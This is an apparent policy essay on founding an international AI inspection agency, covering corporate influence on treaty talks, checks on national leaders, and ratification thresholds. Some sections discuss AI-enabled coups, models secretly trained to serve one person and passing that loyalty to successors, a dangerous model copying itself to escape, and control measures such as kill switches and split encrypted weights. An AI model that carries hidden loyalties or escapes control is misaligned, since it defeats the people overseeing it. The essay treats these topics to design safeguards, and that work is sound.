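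By December 2023, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained three options for its scope. One covered any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, whoever carried it out. Another covered public bodies and their contractors, and required states only to take "appropriate steps" on other companies. A third covered everyone in principle but let states deal with private companies "progressively". The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

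Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) applies the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each state must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, which is true of the principles, but a state that doesn't opt in still has a vague duty to address the risks from private companies' AI. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole", according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

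None of these accounts shows that companies wrote the American position. Hoxtell attributes it mainly to domestic politics, since Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Meta, Microsoft and IBM attended some of the full meetings but said little because they realised early that the treaty would not bind them directly. They were excluded from the drafting room but still got an acceptable outcome, because a powerful government inside it wanted much the same thing. Exclusion hurt campaigners more because they had no such government on their side, though they did help to secure a requirement for states to assess AI's effects on human rights.

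The concession persuaded the United States to sign the treaty in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under Trump. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). An AI agency could not simply copy the text, because Article 3 also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Inspectors bound by it could hardly examine a frontier model before its release.

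### Chief executives among heads of government

At the G7 leaders' working lunch in Évian in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders.

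He told them not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his, and proposed an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies. All three executives urged democracies to cooperate to keep their lead in AI. These proposals may well be sincere, but a body led by Washington and designed to keep democracies ahead would be nearly the opposite of an agency that no single great power controls. The executives also had money at stake, since two of the three companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*).

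Companies have a more permanent place on the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from countries such as Rwanda, Namibia and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. It has no mandate to write a treaty, but its corporate members are building relationships with governments whose votes at a founding conference would each count as much as Japan's.

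The Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026) that Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September. They had no vote, but diplomats who rely on two American executives for their facts may get an incomplete account.

Six days later Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, but an American delegation to a founding conference could still cite it as a reason why international inspectors were unnecessary. Other states would then be bargaining over a standard that Washington and the companies had already agreed on.

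### Tobacco companies and employers

Governments have dealt with corporate influence in two opposite ways. One is to keep companies at a distance, as in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires states to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 tell officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, to do so openly, and to refuse its gifts and draft laws. They also tell governments to make companies disclose information about their production and lobbying.

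States had good evidence for this distrust. In 2000 an expert committee, using internal documents released through American lawsuits, reported that tobacco companies had placed their own consultants in positions at the WHO. The case for treating AI firms the same way is that they too would profit from weak rules, and they know far more than their regulators.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so the guidelines can call the conflict between the industry and public health irreconcilable. AI companies share some of an agency's aims, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. Regulators can also buy cigarettes in a shop and measure the nicotine, but inspectors cannot buy an unreleased model. Article 5.3 also did not solve the problem of government-owned companies. China's delegation to the tobacco negotiations included officials from the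 state tobacco monopoly. An AI conference that excluded private companies could still admit officials whose ministry owned part of a developer.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, instead gives companies votes. Each member state sends four delegates (two for the government, one for employers and one for workers), and each votes independently. A labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast, and then binds only the states that ratify it. One argument for giving companies votes is that it makes their influence visible. Another is that people who must follow a rule know whether it can work, and are more likely to accept it if they helped to write it.

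But the employers' votes make it much easier to block a convention. If 150 states attend and everyone votes, there are 600 votes, and 201 can defeat a convention. The employers have 150 votes, so they need only 51 more, which 26 governments could supply. If only the 150 governments voted, 51 of them would have to object.

At the ILO, workers have as many votes as employers and an organised movement to use them. AI companies face no equivalent single group, because the people affected by AI include employees, artists, patients and people living near data centres, who often want different things. Most countries also have no frontier developer, so their corporate delegates might come from businesses that buy American or Chinese models. That would give American and Chinese AI companies influence in many delegations. Governments founded the ILO itself when they adopted its constitution at the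 Paris Peace Conference, although an American trade union leader, Samuel Gompers, chaired the commission that drafted it.

MacAskill's proposal for an AGI project, published by Forethought, falls between the two models, because companies could invest and share in the profits but not vote or sit on the board. His draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join. He expects their money to help pay for large training runs and thinks the private sector will accept the plan more readily if it can invest.

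Even without votes, companies would still have a lot of power in this project, because it would hire one or more of them to build AGI. The contractor would understand the system better than the board supervising it, as Comsat must have understood Intelsat's satellites better than most member governments did. An inspectorate would have no profits to share, but it could charge companies for inspections without giving them any say in how the inspections were done.

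### Rules for the conference

The tobacco model's limits on contact with industry suit the drafting stage, as long as companies still have to provide evidence. A conference could keep AI companies out of the drafting group but hear them in public sessions, with equal time for researchers, trade unions and campaigners. The WHO did something similar in October 2000, when it heard tobacco companies and other witnesses in public just before governments began negotiating the tobacco treaty.

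A register would record every meeting or message about the charter between delegates and AI companies, including the companies' lobbyists, law firms and any research groups they pay. Delegations would publish each entry within two days and attach any wording the company had suggested. If that wording later appeared in the draft, everyone could see where it came from. The register should also cover the officials at home who write delegates' instructions, but the conference would struggle to check what happened in Washington or Beijing. Governments that reported honestly might look more compromised than those that hid their contacts.

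Delegates, advisers and conference officers would declare their shares, recent employers, research grants and job offers. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer would have to sell that interest or take no part in work on inspection. The conference could also bar its officers from working for a developer for two years afterwards. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many AI researchers hold shares in their present or former employers. Some could not easily sell shares in a private company, so the conference might let them answer technical questions but not take part in drafting.

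The conference would also need its own technical staff. Thirty engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $12 million a year. That total is modest for a treaty on this scale, but the salaries are far higher than the UN normally pays. Many frontier researchers earn much more, so the conference would have to recruit partly from universities, government testing institutes and people who had left the industry. States would pay through fixed contributions so that no donor could threaten to withdraw the money. The engineers would check companies' claims and publish their reasoning, but they would not decide how strict the charter should be.

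The engineers' work would depend on companies answering their questions. A conference has no power to compel a company, so each participating government would have to promise to make its own developers reply, within 14 days for example. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the US government could make that promise. Until then, the conference could at least refuse to hear a company's views on any article if the company had declined to answer questions about it. The engineers could put the same question separately to American, Chinese and European developers and compare the answers. If one said an inspection would take three months and another said three days, the engineers could ask both to explain.

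A delegation benefits from a company's answers only if it can understand them. A fund of $10 million a year could pay for 50 advisers at $200,000 each. Poorer delegations would choose their own advisers and could dismiss them. Small states with similar enough interests could share an adviser. At the 1998 Rome conference, a UN trust fund helped the least developed countries send delegates, but an AI conference would need to pay for expertise as well as travel. Companies could contribute through a general levy, but they should not choose which countries or advisers received the money.

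### Could governments write workable rules without firms?

Excluding companies could produce rules that nobody can carry out. For example, delegates might require inspectors to examine every training run without knowing how many runs a large developer starts in a day. They might also set a limit on computing power that engineers could evade by splitting a run between two sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for limiting companies' influence. From the late 1980s, governments ran trial inspections at commercial chemical plants, and companies advised them on protecting trade secrets, but only states voted on the treaty. The main American chemical manufacturers' association later urged the Senate to ratify it, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. An AI charter could give companies a similar reason to support it by restricting sales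 of advanced chips to countries that refuse inspection.

Consultation does not always win companies over. The American pharmaceutical industry objected to routine inspections under a proposed addition to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the text, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Companies did have secrets to protect, but outsiders could not easily tell how much the risk of exposing them was exaggerated.

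An AI conference could test such claims with trial inspections at one American, one Chinese and one European data centre before it voted on the inspection article. The companies' engineers would explain the systems, and the conference's staff would decide whether the inspections had worked. A company that called a method impossible would have to show where it failed. Developers might still prepare the chosen sites to look unusually good or unusually hard to inspect, so the staff should pick each site from a list at short notice. The trials would need the host governments' consent. If Washington or Beijing refused even a trial, delegates would have good reason to doubt that it would accept inspections under the article.

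## Checking the leaders who negotiate

Even if no company or foreign power has influenced a delegation, it still takes its instructions from a few people at home, who may put their own interests ahead of their country's. Rules that protect states from one another would not help much if the leaders of the strongest states wanted an agency that served them personally.

The case for worrying about this has four premises:

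1. Heads of government and the officials they appoint negotiate treaties, and everyone else sees the text late.
2. An AI agency would have powers over computing and advanced AI.
3. Governments could turn those powers on their own citizens.
4. Two leaders might prefer a shared monopoly on advanced AI to open rules that also bound them.

Executives run negotiations almost everywhere. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) described the Shenzhen meeting as a test of the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Their understanding on military AI, which exists only in officials' accounts, shows that such diplomacy can leave out checks on the people who command the weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would keep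 people in command but put no check on them.

The agency's powers would depend on its charter. A body that only published test results would have little power to abuse. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the agency would record where every large group of AI chips is and which training runs have approval. An international project to build AGI would itself own the most capable model.

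Governments have used Interpol against their critics. It circulates its members' requests to find and arrest people, although its constitution forbids it to take part in political matters. China had a notice out for Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, for about two decades before Interpol deleted it in 2018. A government could similarly ask AI inspectors to examine an opposition newspaper's computers on the pretext of safety.

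The shared monopoly is the least certain premise. It would stop other countries from catching up and keep advanced AI from generals, companies and opposition parties at home. But each leader would have to trust the other not to cheat, and there is no public evidence that Trump and Xi are negotiating anything like this.

Rivals have made such bargains before. Austria, Prussia and Russia competed for territory, yet in 1820 they declared at Troppau that they would act together against revolutions. Austrian troops restored absolute rule in Naples the next year. Britain, whose ministers answered to a parliament, refused to join.

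### Seizing power with AI

A leader who wants to seize power has always needed many people's help. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously against the decree. Yoon lifted it within hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with sufficiently capable AI might not need human soldiers. If AI systems replaced troops and officials and obeyed whoever was in charge, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI developer could also train a model to serve them secretly, and that model might pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers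 and design weapons.

Nobody has yet used AI to seize power, so the argument that someone could rests on what AI might be able to do. It is strongest where armed forces already rely on AI and weakest where a coup would still need thousands of people on the streets. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend forbidding AI systems to help with coups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several branches of government access to equally capable systems.

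An international agency could help with the audits, because inspectors from rival countries would have little reason to overlook one another's hidden loyalties. But the agency would make exclusive access worse if it banned frontier training everywhere except at a project that a few leaders controlled.

### An AGI project that becomes a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. They assume that developers can make an AGI follow the principles they give it. Someone must then write those principles and decide what they mean when they are unclear, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board.

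If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control something far more powerful than any army. MacAskill and Hadshar speculate that the project could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then hand power back only if it chose to.

The project's power would depend on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how much the project needs outsiders. If competitors were only a few months behind, or if factories and power stations took years to build, the project would be influential but would not rule the world. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence does not rule out a very fast and concentrated change. That is a weak claim, but the stakes justify some precautions even if the chance is small.

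They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A government project has no authority above it. Other countries could still threaten it with war or cut off its supply of chip-making equipment, but those threats would be weaker against a consortium that included most of the countries able to make them. So although founders who share control can check one another, their project would face weaker checks from outside.

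MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless think the scenario is a reason to prefer a project run by several democracies under interim terms. They would also give other countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because frightened outsiders might otherwise steal the model or attack the data centres. They hold these views weakly, since they draw them from a single scenario, and they leave the overall case open.

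An agency that only inspects AI would not own a model, so it could hardly use one to become a world government. This is a strong reason to keep inspecting AI separate from building it.

### Would a coalition of democracies stay democratic?

MacAskill's Forethought note on an AGI project gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely than one democracy to become authoritarian. First, each member would fear losing power to the others, so it would demand checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader is much less likely to want to than one picked at random.

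A simple calculation shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to be an autocrat. The median leader wants this only if at least five of them do, which has about a 2 per cent chance of happening. But the median leader decides only if the nine have equal votes. With 52 per cent of the votes, the American president could decide most matters alone, so the risk on those would still be 20 per cent. The argument is stronger for major decisions if they also need the agreement of six of the nine founders.

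In February 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin told MacAskill that some readers had found his proposal dystopian, and asked whether it set up the power grab that Forethought warns about. MacAskill conceded "a huge tension" and called this his main worry about such a project, but said that an American project, the likely alternative, would be worse. In the note, however, he is less sure that an international project would be better than well-regulated private development, partly because the international project would concentrate power more.

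MacAskill also told Wiblin that even five countries were unlikely to all turn authoritarian. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five would do so is about one in 3,000. But a war or an economic crisis could raise the risk in all of them at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that raises each country's risk to 80 per cent, and that its risk is otherwise about 13 per cent. Each country's overall chance is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all five turn authoritarian rises to about one in 30. The project would add another shared risk, because a secret loyalty in its model could affect every member.

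Democracies also tolerate an authoritarian ally when they need it. Portugal was a dictatorship when it became a founding member of NATO in 1949, and NATO kept Greece as a member after army officers seized power there in 1967. The other founders of an AGI project would need the United States far more than NATO needed either country.

MacAskill expects the members to forbid their AI to help an American president stage a self-coup, in which an elected leader takes powers the constitution denies him. They would have good reason to, because an American dictator with AGI would threaten them too. But a leader who feared foreign rivals might care less about abuses in other member countries. He might agree to ignore those abuses if the other leaders ignored his.

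The coalition would also leave out most people, since MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million, roughly 9 per cent of the world's population. In the Forethought note on world government, he and Hadshar argue that this loss is limited. Going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it only by about ten. They add that most beings who matter morally would have no vote either way, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born.

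This may be a fair way to count the moral views on a board, but people want a vote for other reasons too. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta may object to foreign rulers even if those rulers hold a wide range of opinions. If the project became a world government, more than seven billion people would live under it without having chosen it.

MacAskill and Hadshar also fear that including everyone would make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The gap is large, but people were giving opinions about how to govern their own countries, which may not predict how their governments would vote on a board. And if almost a third of people in the likely member countries approve of such rule,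 those countries aren't safe from it either.

In the 1930s the American Clarence Streit campaigned for a union of democracies. The fifteen countries he proposed as founders had two thirds of world trade then, but have about 30 per cent now. The Streit Council is named after him, but its *Why Federalism* (2025) objects that a union without China would become a way to compete with China, which would be unlikely to accept rules it had no part in making. An AI coalition would have the same problem, and a long rivalry would give its leaders an excuse for emergency powers at home.

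Streit also counted the colonies when he boasted that his democracies governed nearly half of humanity. Most of the people he counted had no vote, which shows that a government can be democratic at home and still rule others without their consent.

Bringing China into an AGI project would give an authoritarian government a share in the most powerful technology ever built. China would gain much less from joining an inspectorate, which could not do its job without Chinese consent. The best arrangement is probably an agency that admits both democratic and authoritarian governments, inspects AI, and has no AGI of its own that could be misused.

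### Persuading one president

In April 2024, the *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)*, from Guerreschi's Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, warned that "one, two or a handful of states and their security agencies" were on course to control AI. It said this would not even keep AI safe, and asked a diverse group of states to start the treaty-making instead.

Guerreschi now seeks a treaty through people who might influence Trump because, in his words, "it is all in the hands of two men". His coalition has analysed more than 517 articles and videos to build psychological and philosophical profiles of the people it wants to persuade, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

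A treaty needs the American president's support, however widely others discuss it, and persuading him to negotiate does not put him in charge of the agency. But Guerreschi says a treaty would be good only if it reduced the global concentration of power and wealth. He also recognises that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to dictatorship.

But the campaign tells Trump that the treaty could secure American economic leadership, prevent Chinese dominance and earn him a legacy worth a hundred Nobel Peace Prizes. A president who agreed for those reasons would probably demand terms that delivered those benefits. Altman and Musk, who run companies that the agency would regulate, would have private access to the president while he decided what to ask for.

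The campaign could reduce this risk by publicly committing to oppose any treaty that lacks certain terms, such as a court and an expiry date, and by making the same case to Congress. Guerreschi says that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international AI treaty. If that is right, he could campaign in public too. But open demands might reduce his access to Trump's circle, and he has little other influence.

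### Approval at home

When all 100 American senators vote, 34 can stop a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests that President Clinton had already signed. But a president can often avoid the Senate by calling a deal an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement. A later president can then leave it just as easily, as Donald Trump did.

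China has a similar formal procedure for ratifying treaties, but the Communist Party controls the bodies that approve them, so a vote confirms what party leaders have already decided. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, with about 170 members, decides on the most important treaties, and the cabinet can approve lesser agreements. In 2018 the full Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2.

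The charter could require a vote in each state's legislature before that state joins. This would stop an American president from joining by executive agreement, but it would not make the Chinese vote independent. It would also let a third of the Senate block American membership in an agency that might have restrained the president. And a legislature that votes only on the finished text can reject a weak charter but cannot strengthen it. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but a treaty that Trump negotiated would be unlikely to include a ban.

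Leaders could hide terms in a private side deal. The UN Charter discourages this by barring states from relying on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. An AI charter could go further and void every undisclosed promise about the agency. Two leaders who trusted each other could still keep a secret promise, but neither could ask the agency to enforce it.

Legislators can also check the executive between votes. Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center, told VOA that Congress could complicate the administration's China policy through hearings, investigations and oversight, but she thought Trump's preferences would remain influential.

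Including opposition politicians in a country's delegation would let them see the bargaining as it happened. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace talks in 1919, and the Senate rejected the treaty. In 1945 the American delegation in San Francisco included senior members of Congress from both parties, and the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. But presidents choose whom to take, and politicians who have helped to write a treaty may be less willing to criticise it. China has no legal opposition party to include.

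A citizens' assembly is harder for a leader to pack with allies because its members are ordinary people chosen by lottery. In 2021 a Global Assembly of about 100 people from around the world discussed climate change online and presented its conclusions at the UN summit in Glasgow, but no government had to follow them. An AI conference could ask a similar assembly to question the drafters and publish a verdict before the vote.

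If the assembly's lottery followed population, about 17 of 100 members would live in China and four in the United States. The US government would probably use that imbalance as a reason to reject any verdict it disliked, and the Chinese government could put pressure on the 17 members living in China. Whoever chose the experts could also steer the discussion. The assembly would mostly help by making it embarrassing for leaders to ignore a serious flaw.

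### Limits in the charter

Narrow powers are the simplest safeguard, because leaders cannot misuse a power the agency doesn't have. The charter could let inspectors check only large training runs, and forbid the agency to build frontier models or share its findings with any police force. Governments could still abuse their own powers at home. A narrow agency would also struggle if developers found a dangerous way to train AI that the charter didn't cover.

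The charter could give rule-making, inspection and judgment to separate bodies. The governing council could then write a rule but not choose which laboratory to search or decide whether it had broken the rule. This would protect a firm or university that had offended a powerful member, unless the same few governments chose the council, the chief inspector and the judges. Long single terms for inspectors and judges would help, because they could not lose their posts over an unpopular decision and would have no reappointment to seek.

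Individuals would also need a court where they could sue the agency, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and thousands of people died, but American courts refused to hear the victims' case against the UN.

Courts can sometimes act against governments that carry out an international body's orders. After the UN Security Council listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as a supporter of terrorism, the European Union froze his assets without letting him see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that this had breached his rights, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. But Kadi had waited seven years, and a citizen of a country without independent courts could not have won. An AI agency should therefore have its own tribunal from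 the start, open to individuals as well as states. The tribunal could cancel the agency's decisions, though it would rely on governments to obey its rulings.

An expiry date on the charter would make leaders ask again for powers they had once been given. If the old terms stayed in force until leaders agreed on new ones, those who benefit from them could stall, but letting the whole charter lapse would also end its limits on dangerous AI. One answer is to let the safety limits continue but end the agency's emergency powers and any privileges for its founders.

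Members can also use a review date to make an arrangement permanent. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. That preserved a useful treaty, but the states without nuclear weapons lost their best opportunity to demand disarmament.

MacAskill's draft treaty allows five years after AGI for settling permanent terms. That may be too long, because in the scenario he and Hadshar describe, the project might control the world well before the five years are up. Reviewing the project before it trains each much more capable model would be safer, but it would slow the work and give rivals time to catch up.

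### Kill switches and split weights

Half the computing power in MacAskill's project would be in the United States, so the founders' shared kill switches would have to work even against the American government. If technically feasible, engineers would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

A kill switch that sends a signal to stop is easy to defeat, because whoever holds the building can cut the cable. A better design would stop the machines unless they received fresh permission every day, so that cutting the cable would turn them off. The American government might still rebuild the machines without the switch, or copy the weights to other data centres before they shut down. Foreign technicians on site could raise the alarm but could not stop soldiers.

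The weights could stay in one encrypted file while the members shared the key through a method called secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets a different point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key, but one member can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six members out of nine, engineers use a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Five members together would learn nothing about the key.

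This would protect a stored model much better than one in use. Computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machines might then copy them. Special chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but the members would have to trust whoever designed the chips. If four of the nine founders lost their shares or refused to cooperate, the others could not unlock the model.

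These devices would protect leaders from one another rather than citizens from their leaders. If all nine leaders agreed to misuse the system, they would together control every switch and share. The charter could give each country's executive one share and its legislature or highest court another, and require both to take part. That would be a real check in Canada or Germany, but would add little where one party controls every institution.

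### Acting quickly in an emergency

More checks would slow the agency down. If inspectors found that a dangerous model was copying itself to other computers, it might escape before the council could vote and a tribunal could hold a hearing. Some people who worry about human extinction therefore want very few people in charge, perhaps only one. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view was not insane, but he rejects it. He thinks ruthless people are more likely to gain total power, and that a ruler without equals loses the criticism that might correct his mistakes.

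Speed can also make a decision worse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured air strikes. After almost a week of argument, he chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

The charter could let officials stop an AI system quickly but require a slower process to give anyone new powers. For example, the chief inspector and one judge could suspend a training run for 72 hours, and only the council could extend the suspension. At $2 per chip per hour, a false alarm on a run with 100,000 chips would waste about $14 million. The agency could reimburse the company, which would make companies less likely to resist. No emergency order could change the voting rules, unlock a model's weights or give the agency control of a data centre.

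Even a power to stop AI could be abused. A government might get an opponent's system suspended the week before an election, or shut down one that hospitals in another country relied on. Emergency orders could therefore be limited to the training of new models, with the tribunal's agreement required to stop systems already in everyday use. The agency would then act more slowly against a dangerous system already in use, where delay could do the most harm.

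Governments also tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. The AI charter could limit any emergency order to two extensions, after which the council would have to pass an ordinary rule or let the training run resume.

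## When the charter takes effect and what happens if a great power stays out

None of these limits would bind anyone until the charter entered into force. If the conference made a great power's ratification a condition for entry into force, that power could block the charter even after being outvoted.

Governments did this with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. They negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where India used the consensus rule to block the final text that August. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty could take effect only 180 days after 44 named states had ratified it. These were the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical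 Will. India was one of them, so the treaty still could not take effect unless India ratified it.

Thirty years later, the treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the missing states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine states could keep the treaty from taking effect, even if the other eight ratified.

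Even a state without nuclear weapons can bargain with a veto over whether a treaty takes effect. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* describes how Egypt has told other governments that they can't expect the test ban treaty to take effect unless every state joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers disarm.

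The clause existed because Britain, Russia and China understandably did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Governments negotiating an AI charter would likewise worry about limiting their own developers while a rival's remained unrestricted.

The treaty's organisation has done useful work in the meantime. Its head, Floyd (2026), writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that its network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories has detected every test North Korea has declared. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. States have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. The treaty is not the only reason for the drop, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

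### Six entry-into-force clauses

| Charter | Condition | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Rome Statute | Any 60 states | July 1998 | July 2002 |
| Landmine treaty | Any 40 states | September 1997 | March 1999 |
| US Constitution | Any nine of thirteen states | September 1787 | Ninth state ratified in June 1788 |
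| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 18 states, including three of five named ones | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states, including rich and ex-communist ones with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |

If the charter takes effect after a set number of ratifications, no single state can block it, but this doesn't guarantee that any important state will join. The Rome and Ottawa treaties both took effect without the United States, China or Russia.

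The American founders had the same difficulty with their rule that the Constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it. When New Hampshire became the ninth, Virginia and New York had not decided. The four states still outside had about two fifths of the population, and New York separated New England from the rest. The Constitution was legally in force, but few people thought the union could last without Virginia and New York. Virginia ratified four days later and New York the next month, by 30 votes to 27.

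The IAEA's statute could take effect only after at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada had ratified it. This was a compromise that required the support of most of the five without letting any one of them block the agency alone.

### A threshold of 65 per cent

Guerreschi and Savio cite the Philadelphia convention as their model for requiring ratification by 65 per cent of the participating states. The convention required nine of thirteen states, which is 69 per cent, but a 65 per cent threshold would also have required nine, because 65 per cent of thirteen is 8.45.

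This is a demanding threshold by modern standards. About 160 states took part in the Rome conference, so a 65 per cent rule would have required 104 ratifications instead of 60. The court reached 104 around the end of 2006, more than four years after it came into being.

A ratification threshold set as a percentage of participants is also easier to manipulate than a fixed number. If 60 states take part and 39 must ratify, 22 refusals can block the charter. If a great power then sends 20 friendly governments to the conference with instructions never to ratify, the charter needs 52 ratifications out of 80, and only nine of the original 60 states have to refuse to block it. The conference could prevent this by fixing the number on the day it adopts the charter and counting only the states that voted for it.

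The threshold would keep either great power from blocking the charter, as its designers intend. But it would count a state with no data centres the same as one with most of the world's, so the charter could take effect with almost nothing to inspect.

### How little the agency might govern

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI chip computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries stayed out, the agency would have about 18 per cent left to inspect.

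The problem is worse for frontier models. Dror Poleg charts the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Without either country, an agency could inspect many data centres and still see almost none of the training that worried its founders.

This is a very strong objection, and no voting rule resolves it. Whether it is fatal depends on what the agency is for. Its members would still have a fair amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so the members' 18 per cent would be about 3.6 million. American companies own many of these chips, but a member state could let inspectors into any building on its own soil.

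The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, supply memory for AI systems (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. With the cooperation of the Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments, an agency could count chips as they left the factory and track them to their buyers.

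Customs records could help too. Epoch AI, a private research group, found in published trade data that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. An agency with access to its members' full customs files could make such comparisons continuously.

The same countries could also threaten to withhold supplies. This would hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. The threat is weak against Washington because ASML's best machines use a light source made in California, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and TSMC has begun making chips in the United States. Taiwan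 would also struggle to join an agency as a state, because few governments recognise it as one.

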